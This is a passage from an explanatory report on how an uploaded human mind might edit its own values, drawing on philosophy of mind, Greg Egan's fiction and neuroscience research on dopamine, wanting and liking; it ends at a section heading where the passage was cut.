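# How an uploaded mind could rewrite its own values, and whether it would remain the same person

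## Uploaded minds, values and the settings behind them

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Equipment would scan the brain finely enough to record its neurons and the connections between them, and a program would then reproduce what those neurons do. The resulting mind is called an upload, and it consists of a running model of the brain, called an emulation. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Most writing on the subject asks whether a person could survive the transfer, and less of it asks what an upload could then do to its own motives. Whatever makes a person care more about music than about money has some physical basis in the brain, and in an emulation that basis would be a collection of numbers, such as the strength of a connection or the sensitivity of a receptor. In this report, a motivational parameter is a number of this kind.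 Anyone with access to it, possibly including the upload, could change it. The best-known fictional case is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who uses software to give himself one consuming passion after another.

### From brain to software

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, analyse it layer by layer and load the record into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons one at a time, learn how each behaves and take its place, until the whole brain runs on a computer. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain unharmed, so there would then be two minds with the same past. Chalmers did not expect a scanner that could do this from outside the skull any time soon. For editing motives, the route matters little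 compared with the kind of model it produces.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. The model might also write warmly about playing the piano without necessarily containing anything that corresponds to what motivated the diarist to play. An emulation would contain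 that motivating process, so there would be something to adjust.

Uploading a human mind is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring maps only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at that resolution was about a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked out of some 16,000 identified cells. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. Current models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling by dopamine and similar substances that changes how whole circuits respond. This gap matters for motivation because dopamine greatly affects how strongly an animal pursues things.

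### Readable is not the same as understood

If the engineering succeeds, an emulation will consist of data and rules for updating it. An operator could pause the emulation, look up any quantity in it, save its entire state, change a number and restart it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines owners who save an emulation at its most productive moment, run copies from that point, and judge the copies' loyalties partly by inspecting the software. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adds that an upload might alter itself to mimic the effects of drugs or neurosurgery, or to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue.

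An uploaded mind's values may be hard to edit because people could build the emulation without understanding how the mind works. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the builders need only low-level facts about the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts affect one another. They could know all this without knowing how the parts produce intelligence or, presumably, which of a hundred trillion or more numbers make somebody love Schubert. Sotala therefore expects self-editing to be harder for an upload than for an artificial mind that engineers designed to be easy to understand. Shulman thinks that most experiments with drug-like or surgical alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill.

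In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, the philosopher Peter Suber (2002) predicts that precise tools for changing a mind will arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding it. Suber writes mainly about artificial persons who can revise their own code, but says that human beings will face the same questions once their tools are precise enough. An upload is a human being with such tools, and could set the strength of a neural connection to six decimal places without knowing what the change would do.

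The rest of this report assumes that an upload thinks and feels, because the ethics of self-editing would otherwise have little point. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether this is so. Biological theories hold that only living tissue can have experiences, so an upload would feel nothing. Functionalist theories hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers favours functionalism and argues from gradual replacement. If a person's neurons were replaced one by one with computational parts that behaved in exactly the same way, the person's behaviour would never change. Experience would either vanish at a single swap, fade while the person sincerely reported that all was well, or stay. Chalmers finds the first two outcomes hard to believe and concludes that experience would stay. The argument does not settle the matter, because it needs perfect substitutes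 for neurons to be possible, and a convinced biological theorist can simply accept one of the strange outcomes. Whether the upload is the same person who was scanned is a separate question, since, as Chalmers notes, an exact twin would have the same conscious states and still be somebody else.

### Four things a mind might change about itself

Suppose Ruth owns a piano and thinks playing it well would be worthwhile, but hardly ever practises. She wishes she loved practising. If she were an upload with access to her own parameters, what exactly would she change?

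Ruth might raise her mood, the background feeling that colours everything and isn't about the piano. If she changes nothing else, she spends a cheerful evening on the sofa and doesn't play.

Ruth might change her liking, meaning the pleasure she gets from the piano while she is playing. She would then greatly enjoy an hour of scales once she had started. But the change would not make her any more drawn to the piano beforehand, so on most evenings she would not play and would miss that pleasure.

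Ruth might instead turn up the wanting, which is how strongly she is driven to play the piano. She would then think about it at work, sit down to play before taking her coat off, and stay until midnight. She may get no more pleasure from it than before, and may be rather puzzled by that.

The last values to consider are those Ruth endorses on reflection, meaning what she would still say is worth caring about after thinking it over. An edit to these values might persuade her that music is among the best things in human life, or that it is a waste of time. She could still spend her evenings exactly as before, just as many people sincerely believe in exercise but don't do it.

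In everyday life, liking and wanting tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a desire for tea as a cluster of effects: the person tends to make tea, feels an urge for it, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it and judges that tea would be good. This raises the question of whether liking and wanting can actually occur separately, or only do so in the piano story.

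The best evidence that they do comes from research on dopamine. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they made the same facial expressions of enjoyment as healthy rats. They were like Ruth with only her liking intact. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also gave normal ratings to milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food without making them enjoy it more. People with addictions can feel intense urges for a drug that they no longer expect to like much and sincerely wish to give up, so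 their wanting is at odds with both their liking and their considered values.

"Wanting" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and Robinson distinguish the urge that a cue triggers from a cognitive desire, which has a goal the person can state. "I want to learn this sonata by June" is a cognitive desire, and Ruth can mean it without feeling any urge.

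In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) argues that the split between wanting and liking is only apparent. Rolls's reason is that a single specification of something as a goal explains both the effort to get it and the feeling on getting it, which is an economical arrangement for evolution to produce. The rat findings are hard to reconcile with this view if it means that wanting and liking can never separate. But a rat's facial reaction to sugar is very different from a pianist's enjoyment of a fugue, and a healthy brain may well link wanting and liking as closely as Rolls says. The disagreement matters for an upload because editing whatever marks the piano as a goal might raise wanting and liking together, while editing the response to dopamine might raise wanting alone.

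### Wanting to want

Ruth's wish to love practising is a desire about a desire. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, made such desires central to the philosophy of the will. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) distinguishes first-order desires, of the form "A wants to X", from second-order desires, of the form "A wants to want to X".

A second-order desire need not be a wish to act differently. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel a craving for drugs to understand the patients, but has no wish to take any. When a person does want the new desire to lead to action, Frankfurt calls the wish a second-order volition. Ruth has a second-order volition, because she wants her desire to play the piano to overcome her desire to stay on the sofa. An edit that gave her a vivid longing to play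 but didn't get her to act on it would fail by her own standards.

### Strengthening a goal and installing one

Suber's example of a second-order desire also involves a pianist, who already desires to play and wants to keep or intensify that desire. An edit that intensified it would strengthen a goal the pianist already has. By contrast, a man with no interest in music who edits himself so that the piano becomes the centre of his life adds a new goal.

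An edit counts as strengthening a goal, rather than installing one, if the person already held that goal, however weakly it moved them. Ruth, for example, values playing and has it as an aim, but she feels almost no pull towards practice. An edit would have to create that pull nearly from nothing, but it would still count as strengthening, because it would add motivation to an aim she already has.

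The man without the interest may have good reasons for the edit. Perhaps he is bored, or his wife plays and he would like to share it with her. Those reasons come from goals he already has, but the edit makes him care about the piano for its own sake, and the passion could outlast the marriage. Ruth can check the result of her edit against something she cared about beforehand. He can check whether his marriage is happier, but he had no prior view about how much the piano ought to matter to him, so he has no standard for judging whether the edit has gone too far.

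A mind that intends a modest change to its values can also end up with a drastic one. Suber imagines a machine that tries to become less narcissistic, bungles the revision, and becomes willing to use violence for its own ends, which it would have abhorred before. Even strengthening a value the mind already holds can do harm. If Ruth's desire for music becomes strong enough, she will stop seeing her friends, and the fact that she always valued music does little to make up for that.

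### What is new about a direct edit

People have always worked on their own motives. Ruth could practise at the same hour every day until it became a habit, take lessons, see a therapist about her fear of playing badly, or drink a strong coffee before practising. Suber sorts such methods by two independent measures, how precise the tool is and how deep the change goes. Coffee makes only a shallow change, while education and habit can entrench a way of thinking so firmly that further education cannot dislodge it, though they cannot change everything that surgery can. Brain surgery can go very deep, but it is imprecise. Human beings have never had a tool that was both precise and deep, and rewriting the software of a mind would be one.

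An uploaded mind could rewrite its values quickly. Suber observes that someone trying to stop drinking has a fair idea of what to do, since programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous have had some success, but struggles to find the will to do it day after day. For a mind that can rewrite itself, working out which change to make is very hard, while making it is almost routine. Some willpower would still be necessary, because a drinker whose desire to drink is stronger than the desire to quit would not make the edit even if it were ready. But the edit needs making only once, so an hour of unusual resolve might do what otherwise takes years.

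An edit could also be more selective than a drug, which spreads through the brain and acts wherever there are receptors for it. An edit could alter one group of connections without altering its neighbours. It could make deeper changes than any familiar method, too. Suber's list of deep changes includes making chosen memories permanently impossible to recall, developing a second personality, and immediately believing whatever one wishes to believe. Some of these may be impossible even for software.

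An upload could make an edit to its values reversible by saving a copy of itself beforehand or by setting the edit to expire after a week. Familiar ways of changing a mind don't guarantee a way back. Robinson and Berridge report that the heightened response that repeated drug use produces in vulnerable people can persist for months or years after they stop. Sotala suggests that uploads could try out changes on thousands or even millions of copies and delete the ones that go wrong. If uploads have feelings, though, each copy is somebody, and Suber remarks that the question of murder then has to come before the question of self-improvement.

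Even an intact back-up is useful only if someone is willing to restore it, and the edited person may not want that. If the edited Ruth is delighted with her new life and competent to say so, then on Suber's account restoring the old Ruth would override her consent, much as "deprogramming" a willing religious convert would, unless she had agreed to it before the edit and said clearly what would count as failure. Sotala makes a similar point: a mind that alters itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals may no longer want anyone to repair it.

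The possibility that an uploaded mind could rewrite its own values raises five questions. The first is whether a brain contains anything like a setting for how much a person cares about, for example, the piano. If it does, would someone who holds one set of values ever have reason to choose another? Who controls the settings afterwards, when the mind deciding on the next edit is the product of the last one? Is it good to spend a life satisfying a desire that one chose to create? And after enough edits, does the original person still exist to enjoy that life?

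## Installed convictions and adjustable tastes in Egan's fiction

Peer, in *Permutation City*, lets software pick his next passion at random and is happy with whatever it picks. Egan explored the same idea with other mechanisms before and after that novel. The mechanism determines who chooses the new value, how long it lasts and whether the person can reverse the change. Some of the characters in these stories have ordinary brains with a device added, but an upload could make the same changes by altering its motivational parameters.

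### A conviction switched off for three days

The short story "Axiomatic" (1990) is set in a near future where shops sell brain implants. In a passage that Karen Burnham quotes in her review of Egan's stories for the magazine Strange Horizons, an implant burrows into the brain, sends out tiny machines to link up with the relevant neural systems, and then runs for a set time, "anything from an hour to infinity". The earliest implants gave travellers a few days' command of a foreign language. Later ones, called axiomatics, supply convictions, such as a religion. The name comes from mathematics, where an axiom is a starting assumption of a system, so no argument inside the system can overturn it.

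Mark Carver wants to kill Patrick Anderson, who shot his wife, Amy, during a bank robbery, but he believes that killing is wrong. Anderson testified for the prosecution, received a seven-year sentence and was paroled after five. Carver has bought a gun and practises three hours a week on moving, human-shaped targets, so he lacks only the willingness to fire at a person. He orders an implant that will suspend his objection to killing for three days.

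The implant does this by making Carver certain that human life doesn't matter. That includes Amy's life, so while the implant is running, his love for her and his five years of grief seem to him a bad joke. The edit that makes revenge possible also removes his reason for wanting it, but he shoots Anderson anyway.

Carver made an easy mistake. He saw his conviction as an obstacle to something he wanted, and didn't notice that both depended on the same belief about what a person is worth. If values in a real mind depend on one another like this, someone who deletes one value to serve another may lose both.

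The implant cuts out on schedule, and Carver's old values return, along with his suffering, which is now intense. He clearly remembers a time when neither Amy's death nor Anderson's mattered to him at all. He decides he wants that certainty back and returns to the shop. The timer reversed the implant's change to his brain, but he still remembered how the certainty felt. An upload that set an edit to expire after a week would have the same problem, unless it also erased its memory of the week or went back to a copy saved beforehand.

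### Loyalty to an organisation that nobody has defined

Carver chose his implant, but Nick Stavrianos, a private investigator and former policeman in the novel *Quarantine* (1992), has one that he chose and one that he didn't. His working implants include one that suppresses emotion, which he switched on when his wife died. He could not feel grief in that state, but he bought another implant as a logical solution to it. This one gives him the feeling of loving her and being happy as if she were still alive.

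Nick's search for a missing woman leads him to an organisation called the Ensemble, which captures him and installs a loyalty implant. From then on he sincerely believes in the Ensemble's goals, rather than obeying against his will, and works for it as a security guard.

Nick later meets a group of fellow bearers of the implant who call themselves the Canon. They know the implant makes them loyal, and they are no less loyal for knowing it. But they have noticed that the implant requires loyalty to the Ensemble without defining the Ensemble. They argue that somebody has to define it, and that nobody could be more loyal to it than people whose brains make disloyalty impossible. They conclude that the true Ensemble is whatever they take it to be, and on that basis they have Nick steal the organisation's most valuable invention, another implant.

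This argument is not very good. A woman can be a football club's most devoted supporter without getting to decide which club it is. But the Canon's members have a strong motive to accept the argument, because it lets them follow their own judgement without feeling disloyal. Whoever designed the implant fixed how much its bearers would care but left open what they would care about, and the members' reasoning changes only the object of their loyalty. The bearers don't stay united, either. When one of them uses the stolen invention to spread its powers to the public, Nick tries to stop it.

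Nick loses the implant through a catastrophe rather than by reasoning his way out of it. The catastrophe makes impossible events commonplace across the city, and it also removes the implant that simulated his love for his wife. He finally grieves, and the thought of going back to artificial satisfaction disgusts him. Carver, with his own values restored, wants his implant again. Both men are unedited when they compare their edited and unedited states, and they reach opposite conclusions.

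### Software that holds values in place

In *Diaspora* (1997), Egan imagines communities called polises, whose citizens live entirely as software. Some citizens descend from uploaded humans. In Konishi polis, the rest grow from a "mind seed", which Egan describes in the opening chapter, *Orphanogenesis* (1997). The seed is a string of a billion short fields, each holding one of sixty-four possible instructions.

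The conceptory, the program that creates new citizens, keeps a map of what each field does. Infrastructure fields build the basic architecture that all citizens share, and each has only one instruction known to produce a working mind. Trait fields allow several instructions, each with a known effect on temperament, taste or some trivial detail. In the remaining fields, which Egan calls indeterminate, the conceptory has tried only one instruction and cannot predict what any other would do.

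The citizens know which traits can safely vary because the conceptory has tried the variations, but they have no general theory for predicting the effects of others. The seed contains fifteen million small subprograms that interact as the mind grows. For most untested changes, the only reliable way to predict the result would be to run every computation the new mind would run, which amounts to creating the person. The conceptory therefore tries new variations by occasionally creating "orphans", citizens without parents, and setting a thousand of their indeterminate fields at random. Yatima, the novel's central character, is one of them.

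Repairing a damaged mind is also hard. The conceptory can fix a mind that is still growing, but a local fix may clash with everything around it, and a fix thorough enough to be sure of working may in effect replace the mind with parts copied from healthy ones. Once the mind becomes self-aware, the conceptory can no longer intervene, because nobody can alter a citizen without the citizen's consent. The polis enforces this rule at the deepest level of its software. Egan acknowledges that a citizen who goes mad may spend tens of thousands of subjective years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help.

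Healthy citizens face a slower problem called value drift, in which their values change gradually without anyone intending any of the steps. In a mind modelled on a human one, even the most cherished goals decay with time, and after a dozen human lifespans even the sturdiest personality is liable to disintegrate. The founders of the polises chose not to build a stabiliser into every mind because they feared that the whole species would harden into tribes obsessed with a few self-spreading ideas. Citizens can instead choose an "outlook", a program that runs in the exoself (the non-conscious software that supervises each mind) and reinforces the qualities they value most.

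Mathematicians in Konishi use outlooks to stay absorbed in their work for billions of subjective seconds (a billion seconds is about thirty-two years). Yatima's friend Inoshiro warns that such an outlook will leave Yatima with no interest in anything else, but Yatima thinks it would be "more like a spine than a straitjacket". Both could be right, because a program that restores a love of mathematics whenever it weakens will protect Yatima's interest from gradual decay, but might also undo a change of heart for which Yatima had good reasons.

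Outlooks also allow short experiments. At Inoshiro's urging, Yatima borrows one from another polis to appreciate an artist whose work has always seemed incomprehensible. The exoself first examines a copy of the program. It then maps the parts of Yatima's mind that the program would affect most, before and after, with a sphere for each concept. The sphere for death grows tenfold. The exoself also estimates how likely the outlook is to behave as a parasite, and the result is fairly reassuring but not a guarantee.

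Yatima runs the outlook, finds that clouds and distant trees suddenly stand out, and cries out in grief when the artwork ends. The feelings linger, but Yatima still prefers mathematics. Tools like these would help Ruth, the reluctant pianist with access to her own parameters, because they would show her what an edit will do before she makes it.

From this Yatima concludes, by analogy with geometry, that every mind must contain something that no amount of self-editing can change, short of destroying the old self and constructing a new one. A net of triangles drawn on a sphere always has faces minus edges plus vertices equal to two, however the sphere is stretched or twisted, and the net will never lie flat. A mind may have a far more complicated number of this kind, but Yatima gives no evidence that it does, and the next important outlook in the novel makes that hope seem doubtful.

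### Inoshiro's last choice

Two neutron stars collide, and the radiation ruins the Earth's atmosphere. Yatima and Inoshiro are in Atlanta, in borrowed robot bodies, trying to persuade flesh-and-blood people to protect themselves or upload. Most of the locals eventually agree to take precautions, but they resist uploading. Inoshiro finds the burnt corpse of a woman they had befriended, and Inoshiro and Yatima then spend almost twenty years rescuing survivors, many of them starving and covered in sores. Inoshiro takes this badly, but becomes strangely placid in the last weeks.

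Yatima brings news of a plan to travel to other stars and find out what caused the disaster, expecting Inoshiro to be thrilled. Inoshiro professes great compassion for all conscious beings and says there is nothing to be done. Then a white lotus opens in each of Inoshiro's palms, carrying the address of an outlook. The lotus suggests Buddhism, although the scene never names it.

The outlook is nine centuries old. It installs a set of beliefs about the self and the futility of striving, along with an explicit renunciation of "every mode of reasoning" that could expose the beliefs' faults. Yatima analyses it with a standard tool and finds that nobody who runs it can ever change their mind or let anyone talk them out of it.

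Citizens can normally stop an outlook whenever they like. Inoshiro's is permanent because Inoshiro will never again have a reason to stop it, and Konishi's rule about consent prevents anyone else from doing so without Inoshiro's permission. A rule meant to protect citizens' autonomy therefore protects the program that ended Inoshiro's ability to reconsider.

Yatima believes that Inoshiro wanted an anaesthetic and chose one that dissolved everything Inoshiro had been. Yatima thinks, but cannot say, "What you are now is not Inoshiro", and mourns Inoshiro as the disaster's last victim. Yet Yatima also believes that nobody else has the right to question the choice, let alone reverse it. Yatima can only offer the address of another polis, which Inoshiro gently declines.

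Inoshiro may not be gone. The citizen who declines the offer remembers their friendship, calls Yatima by an old nickname and wishes Yatima well. But the restless curiosity that used to drag Yatima out of the mathematics library and into the world has disappeared, and Egan makes its absence far more obvious than anything that remains.

The conceptory also passes judgement, but on Yatima. Its purpose is to enrich Konishi, and Yatima has just left for the other polis. Inoshiro had the same experiences and has given up on everything, but has stayed, so the conceptory's standard makes Inoshiro the safe citizen. The conceptory cannot prove that Yatima's unusual fields caused the departure, but as a precaution it bars them from all future citizens.

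### A dial for every pleasure

Inoshiro gives up vivid, long-established values, but the narrator of *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997), also called Mark, has almost none to give up. At twelve he has a brain tumour that floods him with a natural opioid, making him beam at his weeping parents as they tell him the diagnosis. A modified virus and a drug destroy the tumour but also kill the healthy neurons that respond to the opioid. For eighteen years nothing gives him any pleasure, and birdsong and the smell of toast fill him with disgust.

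When Mark is thirty, surgeons in Cape Town fill the dead regions of his brain with a polymer foam that can act as a network of neurons. A biomedical researcher named Durrani developed the foam, and Durrani's team takes the network's pattern from the preserved brains of about 4,000 men. Mark gets every connection that any of them had, so the network could in theory be pared down to match any one of the donors. Durrani expects Mark's surviving memories and brain structures to pare it down, much as an artificial limb might adjust to the movements its owner attempts.

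It doesn't happen. The network changes dramatically on the first day, half as much on the second and a tenth as much on the third, and after that hardly at all. Mark has inherited everybody's tastes. He rates no piece of music below 18 out of 20, finds all food delicious and thinks every face beautiful. In a way he is delighted, but he decides that none of this joy belongs to him and asks Durrani to switch the network off.

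She offers him controls instead. He can set how much pleasure a thing gives him by picturing a slider in his field of vision and imagining it moving. When he takes a piece by Beethoven from 19 down to 10, the music is still pleasant, but it sounds like a stirring speech by somebody who doesn't believe a word of it.

These controls set liking, and in the story wanting changes with it. When Mark turns up the pleasure of running, he runs every day, and when he turns up his response to a woman, he thinks about her constantly. Egan treats liking and wanting as a single system, which fits Rolls's view better than it fits the rats that enjoyed sugar but never sought it. If Robinson and Berridge are right, a real version of Mark might love running whenever he did it but never seek it out.

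Some of his wishes survived the loss of pleasure, and they help him decide where to put the sliders. He still wants work, a family and a long life, so he sets himself to crave fruit, and he gives a lean body 16 out of 20 because he could have one. He also keeps two rules from childhood, that he must not deceive himself and must not hurt anyone. In Frankfurt's terms, he has desires about which desires to have, but very few ordinary desires.

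These wishes soon stop guiding his choices. The network has made him equally attracted to men and women, and he wants to settle on one or the other so that he can live a simple, monogamous life. But no scan or gene test can reveal what his orientation would have been. He knows which choice would be easier, but asks himself whose life he would be living if he made it. He can't settle on a career either, because he would have to drop nine-tenths of his interests and has no grounds for choosing which tenth to keep. His rules even allow him to turn up his contentment with solitude and want nothing more.

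In the end he lets chance decide. He keeps his interest in people very low for a week, then turns it up for the next woman who walks into the bookshop where he works. He sets the limits in advance, because the higher the setting, the more he wants to raise it. The woman is Julia, and they fall in love. When he tells her everything, she answers kindly that they chose each other and that it could have gone differently for both of them. A day later she leaves a message saying she can't carry on a relationship with 4,000 dead men.

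Mark could make himself happy about this in seconds, but he leaves the controls alone and lets it hurt. That may be the most important choice he makes about how to use them. He concludes that life without happiness is unbearable, but that happiness is not enough as an end in itself, since he could be perfectly content with his choices and all of them could be wrong. He also decides that other people are in much the same position, because everybody makes a life out of materials inherited from strangers, though he has had to look at the details more closely than most.

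The comparison is partly fair, since nobody chooses the tastes they start with and many marriages begin with a chance meeting. But Mark could cancel his love for someone by moving a slider, which most people cannot do, and this worries him while he is with Julia. He suspects that even if Durrani's team took the controls away, he would never forget where his feelings had come from.

### Which of them modify themselves?

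A change of values is usefully called self-modification when the person whose values change decides on it using the values they already hold. Nick's loyalty implant fails this test, however wholeheartedly he approves of it afterwards. The Canon's reasoning fails too, because its members reinterpret a value that they cannot change. "The Walk", another of Egan's implant stories, has a harder case. An executioner offers his victim an implant that would make the victim share the executioner's philosophy and so accept death. The victim can refuse the implant, but he is a poor example of self-government because he has to choose while facing execution.

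Carver's first implant passes, although he badly misjudged what it would do. The implant that spares Nick his grief also passes, with the reservation that an earlier device had already numbed him when he bought it. An ordinary outlook passes too, although its job is to prevent change, because the citizen chooses it and it makes the citizen's later values different from what they would otherwise have become.

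Adopting the outlook is also a form of self-modification, and the last that Inoshiro will ever carry out. Yatima's grief doesn't change this, because people can make terrible choices about themselves. But Inoshiro made this one after twenty years among the dying, which is a reason to doubt how free it was.

Mark's sliders are the clearest case, since he sets each taste himself, sees the result at once and can put it back. But while he is with Julia, he plans to leave them alone once the network has adapted to his new life, which he expects to take a few weeks. He thinks he could then feel things as naturally as anyone else.

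## How brains set the strength of a desire, and what happens when it is altered

Mark, in *Reasons To Be Cheerful*, changes how much he enjoys Beethoven by imagining a slider. Nobody has a control like that, but neuroscientists can make a rat want something it has always avoided, and can do it overnight. Doctors have also changed what their patients want, mostly by accident, with brain electrodes and drugs for Parkinson's disease. These cases are the best guide to what an upload would have to adjust to change a desire.

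### How a cue comes to be wanted

A woman on her way home smells fresh bread and goes into the bakery, although she had not planned to buy any. The smell attracts her only because she has learned that it goes with bread. Psychologists call the smell a cue, the bread a reward, and this kind of learning Pavlovian. In Pavlovian learning, the cue comes to predict the reward because the two repeatedly occur together, whatever the learner does.

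If she had just eaten a large lunch, she would recognise the smell equally well but walk on, even though she had learned nothing new about it. As *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the strength of this attraction depends on the person's bodily state. Hunger makes food taste better, and on Toates's account it also makes the smell of food more compelling before the first bite.

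The brain combines learning and bodily state largely in circuits that use dopamine. Neurons in the midbrain send dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, a region low in the front half of the brain, and to several areas connected with it. Hunger or a drug such as amphetamine can make these circuits respond more strongly to a food cue. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson call the result incentive salience, which is wanting in the narrow sense of an urge set off by a cue. They attribute it to large, robust brain systems, and pleasure to smaller, more fragile ones.

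Many neuroscientists think dopamine's main job is to help animals learn. They think dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, which is the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The animal uses each error to correct its stored estimate of the value of a cue, such as a smell. If wanting were simply this stored estimate, it could change only through new experience. A person who had only eaten horrible bread would have to eat good bread before the smell of bread could attract her.

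### The gain on wanting

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, built a model in which wanting can change faster than that. They start from the standard formula for learned value:

V(sₜ) = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here sₜ is the animal's situation at time t, for example "the cue has just appeared", and V(sₜ) is the total reward the animal has learned to expect from that point on. The reward at time t is rₜ, which is negative if what happens is unpleasant, and rₜ₊₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away.

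The animal learns these values from the prediction error, δ:

δ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The first two terms are what the animal now has reason to expect, and the last is what it expected before. A positive δ raises the stored value a little and a negative δ lowers it, so the value gradually becomes more accurate over many trials.

Zhang and colleagues leave this learning alone and add a separate formula for how much the animal wants the thing now:

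Ṽ(sₜ) = r̃(rₜ, κ) + γV(sₜ₊₁)

Ṽ(sₜ) is the incentive salience of the situation, κ (kappa) is a positive number that represents the animal's present bodily and brain state, and r̃ is the immediate reward adjusted by κ. When the state is the same as it was during learning, κ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary learned value. An appetite or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1.

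The adjustment takes one of two forms. In the multiplicative form, r̃ = κrₜ, so κ scales the value. In the additive form, r̃ = rₜ + log κ, so κ shifts the value up or down by a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sweet taste that has a learned value of 1.3 and a very salty one at −1.3. Multiplying by a κ of 5 raises the sweet taste to 6.5 but lowers the salty taste to −6.5, making it more repulsive. Adding log 5, about 1.6, raises the salty taste to about 0.3, so the animal now mildly wants it. A κ of 2 would add only about 0.7 and leave it unpleasant.

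A negative multiplier could also turn repulsion into attraction, but it would reverse the animal's rankings. Of three salty drinks, the nastiest would become the best. In real reversals, the drink that was least unpleasant usually becomes the most attractive, and the additive form preserves that order. But the modeller chooses between the two forms according to whether the value changed sign, so the model describes a reversal better than it predicts one.

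The formula does make one precise prediction about an animal that always hears two tones in sequence, the second just before it gets sugar. At the first tone, there is no immediate reward for κ to multiply, so wanting is just the discounted value of the sugar, γr. At the second tone, it is κr. Raising κ should therefore strengthen the response to the second tone but not the first, even though the first is the earliest signal of the sugar. Zhang and colleagues gave rats repeated large doses of amphetamine, waited a month for the lasting effects to develop, and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which carries much of the output of these dopamine circuits. The drug selectively increased firing to the second tone. A single dose just before the test had the same effect.

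Because κ changes wanting but not the stored values, an animal can want something far more than it expects to enjoy it. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the unwelcome cravings of people with addictions. They also give each appetite its own κ, so a hungry rat wants food and a salt-starved rat wants salt. Strengthening one appetite can still strengthen others somewhat, as when people who use cocaine become hypersexual.

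κ is a single number that summarises the combined effect of hormones, dopamine and much else, and nobody has found a molecule or cell in the brain whose level gives its value. Even for salt appetite, the case that suits the model best, dopamine's share is uncertain. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking the dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although shutting down the whole region reduced the motivation for salt. An upload's emulation would contain the hormones' targets and the dopamine receptors as separate quantities, and κ would be at best a label for their combined effect.

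### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Laboratory rats have never been short of salt, so an experiment can give them their first salt hunger. Robinson and Berridge (2013) did this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author on addiction.) They fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the rat got a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall came with sugar water, and a third lever came with no liquid.

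After at least fifty pairings, the rats ran to the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

One night the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They showed no more interest in the sugar lever than before and still ignored the blank one.

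The rats must have remembered that the lever signaled an intensely salty taste, and their lack of sodium gave that taste a new value. Trial-and-error learning cannot explain why they approached the lever, because they had never had a good experience with it or with that much salt. If they had remembered the lever only as a sign of something horrible, they would have had no reason to approach it. When Robinson and Berridge later restored the rats' sodium, some of the old aversion came back, although the rats had not tasted the very salty water again in the meantime.

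Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being highly active, in 21 other rats. In part of the nucleus accumbens, the salt lever and salt hunger together raised Fos by 1,700 per cent. Salt hunger without the lever raised it less, and in fewer places. This roughly fits the model, in which neither the learning nor the bodily state should be enough alone.

In the salt experiment, wanting and liking rose together, although the experiment is sometimes taken as a case of wanting without liking. More than 80 per cent of the rats made the facial movements of enjoyment towards the lever before they had tasted anything. Once the salty water flowed again, they made about forty times as many of these movements as on any earlier day. It was their past experience that their wanting no longer matched.

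Salt hunger is also a very old appetite, with its own hormones and brain receptors. Wild animals need it. Elephants in Kenya, for example, reportedly follow volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have chewed salty rock before. The injections activated a system that had already evolved to make animals seek salt. No hormone makes people want to practice the piano, so the experiment is weak evidence that anyone could use the same system to create a desire for something they chose.

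### A laser that chooses the target

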